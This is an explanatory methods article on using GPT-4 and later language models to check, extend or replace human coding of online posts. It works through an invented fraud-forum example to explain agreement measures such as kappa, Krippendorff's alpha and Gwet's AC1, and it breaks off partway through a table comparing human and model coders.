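# Using GPT-4 and other language models to check human coding of online posts

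## What does it mean to have a language model check human coding?

Content analysis is a research method in which people, called coders, read documents and sort them into categories by written rules, and the researcher counts what the documents contain. Political scientists use it on speeches and tweets, and public health researchers use it on posts about vaping or vaccines. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that produce text in reply to written instructions, for a growing share of this sorting. Some replace human coders with the model, while others keep the coders and use either one to check the other.

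Human coding was in use long before language models. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The researcher turns the concepts in a research question into categories and writes a codebook with definitions, instructions and examples for assigning each one. Two or more people separately apply the codebook to the same sample. If they agree often enough, the team codes a larger sample.

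*Puff Bars, Tobacco Policy Evasion, and Nicotine Dependence*, an analysis of tweets about a disposable e-cigarette, followed this routine. Two people coded four rounds of 100 tweets, and the lead author settled any disagreements they could not resolve. Once their agreement was good on every category, they split the remaining tweets between them, so only one person coded each of those tweets.

Researchers use human codes as reference labels, the standard for judging any other coder, including a model. Ideally, two people code each post and any disagreements are settled. Reference labels can be wrong. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) reused a well-known set of tweets about content moderation that two trained assistants had coded. The assistants' Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 for whether a tweet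 was relevant, but only 0.63 for the stance it took.

Language models appeal to researchers because they can code large numbers of posts. At a minute per post, one person would need about 1,700 hours to code 100,000 posts, and double coding would take twice that. Pipal and colleagues estimate that a mid-priced model can code 100,000 tweets on four variables for about $337, assuming a separate request for each variable of each tweet, or 400,000 requests. Combining several tweets and variables in each request brings the cost under $50.

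### One post, from codebook to label

Take an invented forum for buyers and sellers of used electronics. The research question is what share of its posts come from people who have lost something to fraud. The codebook has this entry:

> Victim report. Code 1 if the author describes losing money or goods through someone else's deception. Code 0 if the author only passes on a warning, asks whether an offer is genuine, or describes a loss with an innocent cause.

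And one member writes:

> Paid £80 for a "barely used" phone on Friday. Seller's account was gone by Saturday. Anyone else dealt with him?

One human coder gives this a 1, because the buyer paid and the seller vanished. The other gives it a 0, because the author never says that the phone failed to arrive. A supervisor rules for 1, which becomes the reference label, and adds a rule to the codebook that a seller disappearing after payment counts as deception.

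For the LLM annotator, a short script builds a prompt from a sentence describing the task, the codebook entry, the post and an instruction to answer with 1 or 0 only. The script sends the prompt through the company's API, the interface that lets one program call another. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If "1" gets 80% and "0" gets 19%, the model returns "1" when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. The script then records that answer beside the post's number. As Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the answer is the most likely continuation of the prompt, which may not be the correct label. Sometimes the model returns no usable label. Researchers call this a refusal if the model declined to answer.

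Real prompts can be about this simple. For *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the model the same instructions they had written for their student coders, then one tweet and a request to label it. They opened a new session for every tweet so that earlier tweets could not affect the label.

Precision and recall measure how accurate the model's labels are. Suppose the forum has 10,000 posts and 500 of them are victim reports, so the prevalence of the category is 5%. The model labels 600 posts as victim reports, and 400 of those labels are right. Its precision, the share of the posts it labeled as victim reports that really are, is 67%. Its recall, the share of the real victim reports that it found, is 80%. Researchers don't know the true number of victim reports in advance, so they estimate all three figures from a validation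 sample, a set of posts that humans have coded and that were not used in writing the prompt. Small samples give unreliable estimates for rare categories because they contain so few examples. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) describes a case in which humans had coded only 50 of 68,000 posts. At a prevalence of 5%, a sample of that size would contain about two or three victim reports.

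### Four procedures that go by one name

"We used GPT-4 to check our coding" can describe at least four different things, and the evidence each one yields is different.

The model can act as a second coder, coding posts that humans have already coded without seeing their codes. Disagreements can reveal slips and ambiguous codebook entries. For example, if a human codes a post about a vanished phone seller as 0 (not fraud) and the model codes it as 1 (fraud), the researcher has a reason to reread the post. In *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024), the researchers picked out the messages for which no version of their prompt had produced the human code. They reviewed each message independently and then discussed it, with "human coding error" among the possible verdicts. Agreement is less informative because the human and the model can make the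 same mistake. Both might treat the seller's disappearance as proof of fraud, even though the phone may have arrived later.

Agreement with a model also doesn't replace agreement between people. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), one researcher and three models coded the same interviews, and the models had no access to the researcher's codes. On an alpha scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the researcher was 0.80 for GPT 5.2, 0.76 for Claude 4.5 and 0.72 for Gemini 3. These figures are respectable, but the comparison includes only one human, and that researcher had revised the codebook after a first pass in which the models could propose their own codes. Chew and colleagues recommend having two humans code the calibration sample where possible, so that human-model agreement can be compared with human-human agreement.

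A language model can also extend human coding by applying the humans' codebook to posts that no human has coded. This covers more posts, but how far the labels can be trusted depends on how well the model agrees with human coders on a validation sample. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers developed a codebook by hand and had GPT-4o use it to label the full set of student messages. They compared the model's labels with human labels on 100 messages per category and got kappas from 0.75 to 0.91.

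The results were much worse in *And the Next Thing You Know*, a study of slippery-slope thinking on Reddit. Its prompt was a single question with a three-point scale and no definition of the concept. Two of the researchers coded 409 comments without seeing ChatGPT's codes. On the 391 comments that ChatGPT had also coded, the human and ChatGPT codes were identical 67.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. The missing definition may be part of the reason, though slippery-slope thinking is also harder to spot than a request for information. Even a good result on a sample gives only an average error rate for similar posts, so the researcher still doesn't know which of the posts that no human coded have the wrong label. And if the human codes rest on a poor definition, using the model to code the rest of the forum repeats the same mistake there.

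Sometimes the model codes first, and humans then accept or reject its codes. This review is quick and can show that the labels look reasonable to a reader. But seeing a code tends to pull the reader towards it (anchoring), so acceptance is weaker evidence than a match between codes assigned independently. If reviewers read only the posts that the model labelled as victim reports, they can estimate precision, but they won't see the reports it missed.

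In *AI Coding with Few-Shot Prompting for Thematic Analysis* (2025), three reviewers rated their agreement with codes that a GPT model had assigned. A miscommunication in the first round invalidated the ratings for every passage the model had labeled irrelevant, so the researchers could report consensus only for the rest. In the final round, which covered the whole dataset, reviewers almost always accepted "irrelevant" but accepted the substantive codes less often, so a single overall figure would have overstated their agreement with the substantive codes.

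*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, avoided the anchoring problem by having a human code posts without seeing the models' codes. Three models coded 5,504 posts, and the human coded 125 posts from a validation batch. Human and model codes matched in about 87% of cases, even though the sample deliberately included extra posts on which the models had disagreed.

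Last, the model can break ties between humans. The clearest early case is *PeaCoK* (2023), a collection of about 100,000 statements on what different kinds of people are like and do. Two crowd workers labelled each statement, and where they disagreed, InstructGPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, provided a third vote. On the main label, which had several options, the workers disagreed 41,161 times. The model's choice matched one of theirs in about 73% of those disputes, and the remaining 10,913 were marked "controversial". Two other labels had only two options each, so the third vote always produced a majority, and the model alone decided more than 55,000 disputes.

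When a language model breaks a tie between human coders, we learn which side its answer matches, but we need separate evidence to know whether that side is right. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) collected some in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, which is about screening medical papers, not coding posts. Their two human reviewers disagreed on seven of 251 papers, and GPT-5's decision matched a senior colleague's final ruling on all seven. This is encouraging, but seven papers is a small sample.

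*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where different models mostly agreed, but 60% of the time on texts where the models diverged. The same texts seem to be hard for both people and models, so a model used to settle a dispute between human coders is probably labeling the posts where it is least reliable. Settling disputes this way can also hide gaps in the codebook. The disagreement over the phone post led to a better codebook, whereas a third vote would have produced a 1 and left the gap in the rules.

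### GPT-4 as an annotator, 2023 to 2026

The paper that did most to popularise the practice tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model then behind ChatGPT, rather than GPT-4. In March 2023 Gilardi and colleagues compared the model with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Over 6,183 tweets and news articles, the model was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, and it cost less than $0.003 a label.

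"Accuracy" here meant agreement with trained students, measured only on texts that two students had coded the same way. The paper also reports "intercoder agreement" of 91% to 97% for the model, against 79% for the students. The model's figure compares two runs of the same model, so it shows consistency rather than agreement between independent coders.

A month later, Törnberg (2023) tested GPT-4 as an annotator in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, using it to predict the party of US senators from 500 of their tweets. The predictions could be checked against the senators' real party, without relying on human coding. GPT-4 did better than each of two political scientists, neither a specialist in US politics, and better than the combined vote of ten crowd workers per tweet. The result was strong, but the task was unusual because most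 codebook categories can't be checked against an outside fact in this way. *Decoding Complexity* (2024) did compare models with human codes, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three coding tasks. On the easiest task, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as well as they agreed with each other, but on the hardest, its agreement with humans was only moderate, while agreement among humans was substantial.

Researchers publishing in leading journals adopted language models slowly. Desai and colleagues reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025 and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, none of them from 2022. Of these, 25 used the model to label data, and OpenAI's models were the most common choice. By the end of that period, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had succeeded GPT-4.

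All three models are now old. When Pipal and colleagues recoded the Gilardi tweets in 2026, they used eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series and is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A researcher can therefore infer little from a weak GPT-4 score in 2023 about how a current model would code the same posts.

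Most of the early results also can't be rerun, because OpenAI withdraws old model snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its updated list of mid-November 2026, which no longer lists the October group among upcoming shutdowns.

| Snapshot | Shutdown in the API |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
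| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 |

GPT-4 is no longer available through the standard API, and two GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 will be removed within a few weeks. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI (2026) set the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for 13 February 2026. The researchers who labelled the student messages recorded their exact snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, but nobody can now repeat their run through the standard API. Desai and colleagues found that papers using commercial models often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", so readers cannot tell which model produced the labels.

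## How is agreement between a model and human coders measured?

Researchers measure agreement with several formulas, and the same labels can score 0.96 on one and 0.62 on another. The formulas differ mainly in how much of the agreement they attribute to chance. In the electronics forum example, the validation sample might contain 1,000 posts. The human coders might mark 50 of them as victim reports and the model 60, with 35 posts marked by both.

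| | Model: victim report | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: victim report | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Humans: other | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The model missed 15 of the victim reports that the humans had marked and added 25 that they had not, so there are 40 disagreements. If we take the human codes as correct, the model's precision is 35/60, or 58%, and its recall is 35/50, or 70%.

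### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of posts on which the two coders match:

> percent agreement = (both yes + both no) / all posts = (35 + 925) / 1,000 = 96%

Percent agreement does not correct for matches that happen by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives two reasons why percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Coders who guess at random will match half the time with two categories but only a third of the time with three, so a codebook with fewer categories gets a higher score. Coders also match more often when one category is very common, because both usually choose it.

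That second problem is serious on the forum. A script that returned 0 for every post would find no victim reports but still agree with the human coders 95% of the time, only one percentage point less than the model's 96%.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

> kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

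Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. *e* is calculated as if the humans and the model labeled posts at random, with the humans labeling 5% of them "yes" and the model 6%. Both would label 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of posts "yes" and 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% "no", so *e* is 0.896. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.62. The faulty script has a kappa of exactly 0.

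Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For two coders and a yes-or-no category, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shorter version:

> alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

In this version, *d* is the number of posts on which the coders differ, *n* is the number of labels from both coders together, and *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of yes and no labels. For the forum, the formula gives 1 − (1,999 × 40) / (1,890 × 110), which is also 0.62.

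Chance agreement is calculated for kappa as if each coder guessed at their own rate, and for alpha as if both drew at random from the pooled labels. The difference hardly matters when the rates are as close as 5% and 6%. If the model instead marked 200 posts, including all 50 of the humans' victim reports, kappa would be 0.35 and alpha 0.31, because kappa's estimate of chance disagreement includes some of the disagreement that comes from the model marking too many posts. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled measure such as alpha for testing whether other coders could reproduce the labels, though they find that the choice seldom changes the result much.

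Alpha also works with any number of coders and with missing labels, which is why Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure. The calculation uses pairs of labels on the same post, so it excludes posts with only one label. If one human and one model code the sample and the model refuses to label 30 posts, those posts don't affect alpha, and readers will only know about the refusals if the researcher reports them separately.

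Alpha can also treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. Krippendorff gives an example with a small set of labels from four coders, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Researchers who code the severity of a fraud from 1 to 5 therefore need to report which version they used.

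### Why rare categories lower kappa

If the humans mark 500 of the 1,000 posts as victim reports and the model marks 510, with the same 40 errors (15 missed and 25 added), they agree on 485 victim reports and 475 other posts, so percent agreement is still 96%. The table includes Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure.

| Measure | Humans mark 50 | Humans mark 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
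| Agreement expected by chance, for kappa | 89.6% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 58% | 95% |
| Recall | 70% | 97% |

When victim reports are rare, chance alone gives 89.6% agreement, so a model can improve on chance by at most 10.4 percentage points. The 40 errors lower agreement by 4 points, or 38% of that possible improvement. When half the posts are victim reports, chance gives 50% agreement, and the same errors take away only 8% of the possible 50-point improvement.

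Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one coder's yes labels that the other coder also gave. The humans and the model marked an average of 55 posts and agreed on 35, a share of 0.64. This share is also the F1 score, which machine-learning papers use to combine precision and recall. The 925 ordinary posts barely affect kappa, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.62 reflects a real difference: 40 errors are a much larger problem among 50 victim reports than among 500.

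Kappa becomes useless when almost every item in a sample belongs to one category. For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort 3,133 requests by whether they asked for working code or only for information. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two coders. In one source of 320 requests, every model chose "code" every time, and the paper reports a kappa of 1.000. In another source, "code" won the majority vote on all 473 requests, yet kappa was −0.001. A few stray labels can cause that difference. Neither sample could test whether the models recognise a request for information, since by majority vote neither contained any.

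### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Kappa can be low even when coders almost always agree, which many researchers find absurd and call the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators record whether each of 57 medical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. They report 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. The 84% seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, since AC1 can't exceed the average agreement between pairs. They conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate to use.

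Gwet, in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, argues that kappa rests on an unrealistic idea of chance. Its chance term is the agreement we would see if the coders labelled every post independently of each other, but coders normally have good reasons for their labels on easy posts, and guess only on some of the hard ones. AC1 therefore counts as chance only the agreement that comes from guessing. It has the same form as kappa with a different chance term:

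> AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2π(1 − π)

Here *π* is the average of the two coders' rates, which is 5.5% on the forum. With *q* categories, *g* is the sum of *π*(1 − *π*) over all the categories, divided by *q* − 1.

Nobody can observe which posts the coders guessed on, so Gwet estimates the share of guessed posts as 4π(1 − π) and assumes that the coders agree on half of them. For the forum, the estimated share is 21%, chance agreement is 10.4%, and AC1 is 0.96.

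Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is also how often two coders with the same rate would disagree if they labelled independently. They argue that AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises as a category gets rarer. In their example, two raters each mark 90% of cases as positive and overlap as little as possible, so they agree on 80% of cases. Kappa is −0.11, which is worse than chance, while AC1 is 0.76.

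On the forum, where victim reports are rare, AC1 barely differs between the faulty script and the model. The script never finds a victim report and gets 0.95, while the model finds 70% of them and gets 0.96. Gwet's estimate of guessing is also odd when half the posts are victim reports, because the formula then implies that coders guessed on practically every post, even though the posts are no harder to code than when reports are rare.

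AC1 is a poor choice when the rare category is the subject of the study, because it hardly separates a useful model from a useless one, although Gwet is right that real coders don't label at random. The medical trials show the same weakness. One evaluator never used the "community" label and the other two used it four and six times, so the high AC1 is almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a community trial. Researchers who report AC1 can print the table's four counts beside it so that readers can calculate the other measures.

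A model can look much better on one measure of agreement than on another. Babinski, Karley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inflammatory Bowel Disease Discourse on Reddit Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared GPT-3.5 with two human raters. For the sentiment of a post, Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 and AC1 was 0.78, so someone who saw only AC1 would think the raters had little trouble with sentiment. For whether a post mentioned COVID-19, kappa was 0.82 and AC1 was 0.98.

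### Posts with several codes

So far each post has had one label. Many codebooks allow several, and then two coders can be partly right. Jaccard similarity is the number of codes that both coders gave a post, divided by the number that at least one of them gave:

> Jaccard similarity = codes in common / all codes used by either coder

Suppose a human codes a post as a victim report and a warning, and the model assigns both codes plus a third, request for help. Two of the three codes match, so the similarity is 0.67. An exact-match rule would score the post as 0. Researchers usually average the similarity over all posts.

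Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance agreement, and its average depends heavily on how the researcher scores posts that neither coder gave any code. For those posts, the formula is zero divided by zero. In the original forum sample, with "victim report" as the only code, the average is 0.96 if the 925 posts without a code from either coder count as perfect matches, and 35/75, or 0.47, if they are left out. Researchers who report an average Jaccard similarity should say which rule they used.

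Researchers can correct for chance by using 1 minus the Jaccard similarity as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha. But Artstein and Poesio warn that there are several reasonable ways to measure the distance between two sets of codes, and that each gives a different alpha for the same labels. It is often clearer to treat each code as a yes-or-no question and report a separate kappa or alpha for each.

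### Where the usual thresholds come from

A kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" agreement according to the most popular set of labels, but it is too low even for tentative conclusions under the usual rule in content analysis.

The labels for kappa values come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Their example was two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis in 218 patients from Winnipeg and New Orleans. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They had no evidence that, for example, conclusions from data with a kappa of 0.61 hold up better than those from data with a kappa of 0.59.

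The cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.667 go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace 0.80 to his observation that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability falls below it. Artstein and Poesio report that he introduced 0.667 very cautiously, and by 2004 was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". The 2004 edition of the book, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, describes 0.80 as customary and 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions.

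Researchers have since applied both sets of thresholds to measures they were not meant for. Computational linguists applied Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha to kappa, which does little harm because the two are usually close. Applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 does much more harm. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, did this early on, and many others followed. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Their agreement is "substantial" by its kappa of 0.63 but "almost perfect" by its AC1 of 0.885.

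No agreement threshold can correct for systematic disagreement. Reidsma and Carletta point out that Krippendorff's rule holds only if the disagreements are random. In their simulations, a program learned to label data from imperfect human codes. It mostly learned to ignore random mistakes, but when the coders overused one label, it learned to overuse that label too and then scored well against the same flawed codes. Where the real pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with a kappa above 0.8. The direction of the errors therefore matters as well as their number. On the forum, the model added 25 victim reports and missed 15, so it would overstate how common fraud is.

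All of these cut-offs are conventions, although 0.80 is better supported than the rest. According to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A kappa of 0.62 might be enough to pick out posts for a person to read, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that fraud reports rose by 10% in a year.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model gets 83 out of 100 randomly chosen posts right. Another 100 posts would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this creates: if we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. One good method for proportions is the Wilson interval:

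> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.83, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. A model that scored 83% could easily be no better than one that scored 78%. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many posts.

Percent agreement uses all 1,000 posts in the forum sample, so its interval is narrow, from 95% to 97%. Recall uses only the 50 posts that the humans marked, and its interval is wider, from 56% to 81%. Precision uses only the 60 posts that the model marked, and its interval is from 46% to 70%.

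Kappa and alpha need intervals as well. The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.51 to 0.72 for the forum's kappa, so the true value could be above or below 0.667. Another method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 1,000 posts at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Young and Moody used 10,000 rounds and got an interval of 0.862 to 0.888 around an overall kappa of 0.876.

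Some studies give a p-value instead. Babinski and colleagues list p < 0.001 for every coefficient, which shows only that the raters agreed more often than they would by chance. Cohen called such a finding trivial in the 1960 paper that introduced kappa. Babinski and colleagues split their 397 validation posts between questions, so the sentiment figures are based on 117 posts and the age figures on 35.

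None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the human codes. They also assume a random sample, so they provide little information about posts from a different forum or a later year.

### Separate figures for each category, and for the humans

An overall score can hide a model's failure on one category. Suppose the forum's codebook has three categories, and a sample of 1,000 posts contains 700 sale listings, 250 questions and 50 victim reports. The model correctly labels 98% of the listings, 94% of the questions and 40% of the victim reports. Its overall accuracy is 94%, even though it misses most of the posts the study is about. An overall kappa can hide this too, because the listings and questions supply most of the agreement. Reidsma and Carletta repeat Krippendorff's advice to calculate reliability for each category and concentrate on the "distinctions that matter" for the study's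 conclusions.

Agreement can also differ between sources of posts. Young and Moody report an overall kappa of 0.876, which combines 0.942 on one set of requests with 0.775 on another, which had the most borderline cases. A researcher who plans to use the models on borderline cases should expect a kappa closer to 0.775.

The meaning of a model's score also depends on how much the human coders agree with each other. Suppose a model reached a kappa of 0.62 against one of the two assistants who coded the content moderation tweets. On stance, where the assistants' kappa with each other was 0.63, the model would be doing about as well as a second trained person, and the researcher should probably attribute the disagreement to the codebook or the difficulty of the task. On relevance, where the assistants' kappa was 0.88, the same score would mean the model was much worse than a person.

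Comparing model-human agreement with agreement between two human coders works only if the researcher calculates both with the same measure on the same posts, because kappa changes with how common a code is. The researcher should also use the codes each person gave before any discussion. The labels two people agree on after discussion usually contain fewer slips than either person's own codes, so a model can match those labels better than the two people matched each other, even if it is no better a coder than either of them.

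Pooling the humans and the model in one coefficient makes it impossible to compare human-model agreement with agreement between the humans. Babinski and colleagues did this, so their kappa of 0.53 for sentiment could mean that GPT-3.5 disagreed with both humans or that the humans disagreed with each other. Similarly, an average agreement of 80% among two humans and a model could mean that every pair matched 80% of the time, or that the humans matched each other 96% of the time and the model matched each of them only 72% of the time. With only three pairs, a study can report agreement for each one.

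## How closely do models match human coders, and who is wrong when they differ?

On many coding tasks, the best models of 2026 agree with human coders about as often as human coders agree with each other. The models used in the first studies did not, and agreement is still much lower for some current models and some categories. When models were poor, researchers could treat almost every mismatch as the model's mistake, but with a good model there is a real chance that the human coder made a mistake or that the codebook doesn't settle the question.

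### From GPT-3.5 to current models

*Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024) provided some of the early evidence that a model could handle difficult codes. Dunivin used GPT-4 to code New York Times passages that mention the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. The passages averaged 94 words, longer than many posts, and several of the nine codes required working out who was speaking and why. Dunivin gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts and compared their codes with human codes for 111 passages.

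| Code | Passages with the code | GPT-4 kappa | GPT-3.5 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something lasting is named after Du Bois | 13 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Du Bois as an activist | 23 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Du Bois as one of several figures standing for an era or culture | 26 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Mention of his scholarly work | 24 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Social or political advocacy | 51 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| An academic organisation engages with his legacy | 30 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
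| Du Bois as a scholar | 27 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| His work with activist or academic organisations | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| An activist organisation engages with his legacy | 11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Mean | | 0.68 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of the nine codes, but this depended on the prompt. Its mean kappa was 0.68 when the prompt asked for a justification before the code and 0.59 when it didn't. Putting all nine codes in one prompt, instead of using a separate prompt for each, lowered the mean to 0.60.

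Dunivin also had to rewrite the codebook. One code, titled "Academic Repute", was for passages in which academics invoke Du Bois. Human coders understood this, but GPT-4 kept applying the code to passages about Du Bois's own standing as an academic until Dunivin renamed it "Out of the Mouth of Academics". Human coders bring knowledge from meetings and conversations that a model doesn't have.

Dunivin calls the results on the best codes human-equivalent, based on the conventional thresholds for kappa rather than the kappa between two people coding the same passages. Some codes were also so rare that a few different labels would have changed their kappa a lot.

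A newer model doesn't always do better than an older one. Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same 560 comments from YouTube and Twitter. In each comment, someone objected to what another user had posted, and the task was to identify which of seven tactics they used, such as insulting the other user or threatening violence. The researchers tried four prompts. These are the average F1 scores over the seven tactics, counting a tactic that the model never found as zero:

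| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the tactics, with examples | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Definitions, with examples | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Names, examples and a "no match" option | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| A separate yes-or-no question for each tactic | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with every prompt. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4 with three of the prompts but much worse with the fourth, which asked yes-or-no questions and led it to find no physical threats at all. Green and colleagues suggest that further training may have made GPT-4o too specialised for this task. I doubt this is the main cause, since its F1 for physical threats was between 0.86 and 0.91 with the other prompts. A fault in the prompt, or in how the script read the answers, would better explain the failure. Either way, the score depends on the prompt as well as the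 model, and a researcher who had tried only the yes-or-no questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4o.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and recent models is much larger. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a public test for comparing models on coding tasks. Its first dataset has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, which models sort into praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and descriptions of procedure. Haman tested 59 models, most of them cheap, in September 2025. Half of the dataset has equal numbers of each category, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the reference label for 79.6% of those posts. Haman built the other half from sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong, but the ten best models still scored between 97% and almost 100% on the whole dataset.

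The rest did worst on sarcasm. On average, the 59 models found 52% of the sarcastic posts in the balanced half and at least 93% of the posts in every other category. One post enthusiastically praised a study whose result held up as long as the researchers kept participant 12 in the sample. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the post as mockery.

ContentBench doesn't measure how closely models match people, because no human team produced its reference labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post was included only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked the labels by eye. The scores therefore show how well cheaper models reproduce the labels of stronger ones on posts where the stronger ones agree. The four highest-scoring models are all from the Gemini family, as is one of the three models that labeled the posts.

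Many tests of models against human codes use public datasets, so a model may have seen the posts and their labels during training. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) avoided this problem in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* by having GPT-4 repeat 27 coding tasks from 11 password-protected datasets. How well a model does also depends heavily on the task. In GPT-4 tests that Pangakis and colleagues published in 2023, F1 ranged from 0.059 to 0.969, according to *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025). An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do with a new codebook.

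### People and models on the same texts

The fairest comparison gives people and models the same texts and the same instructions, then measures agreement between every pair. Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean did this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using material from 14 published political science studies. They picked one yes-or-no concept from each study, such as negative campaigning or gun control, and drew 100 texts at random. All three, who were Ph.D. students, coded every text separately without discussing hard cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded the same texts.

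Agreement among the human coders varied widely, with an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into two groups, seven with alphas above 0.4 and seven with alphas below it.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
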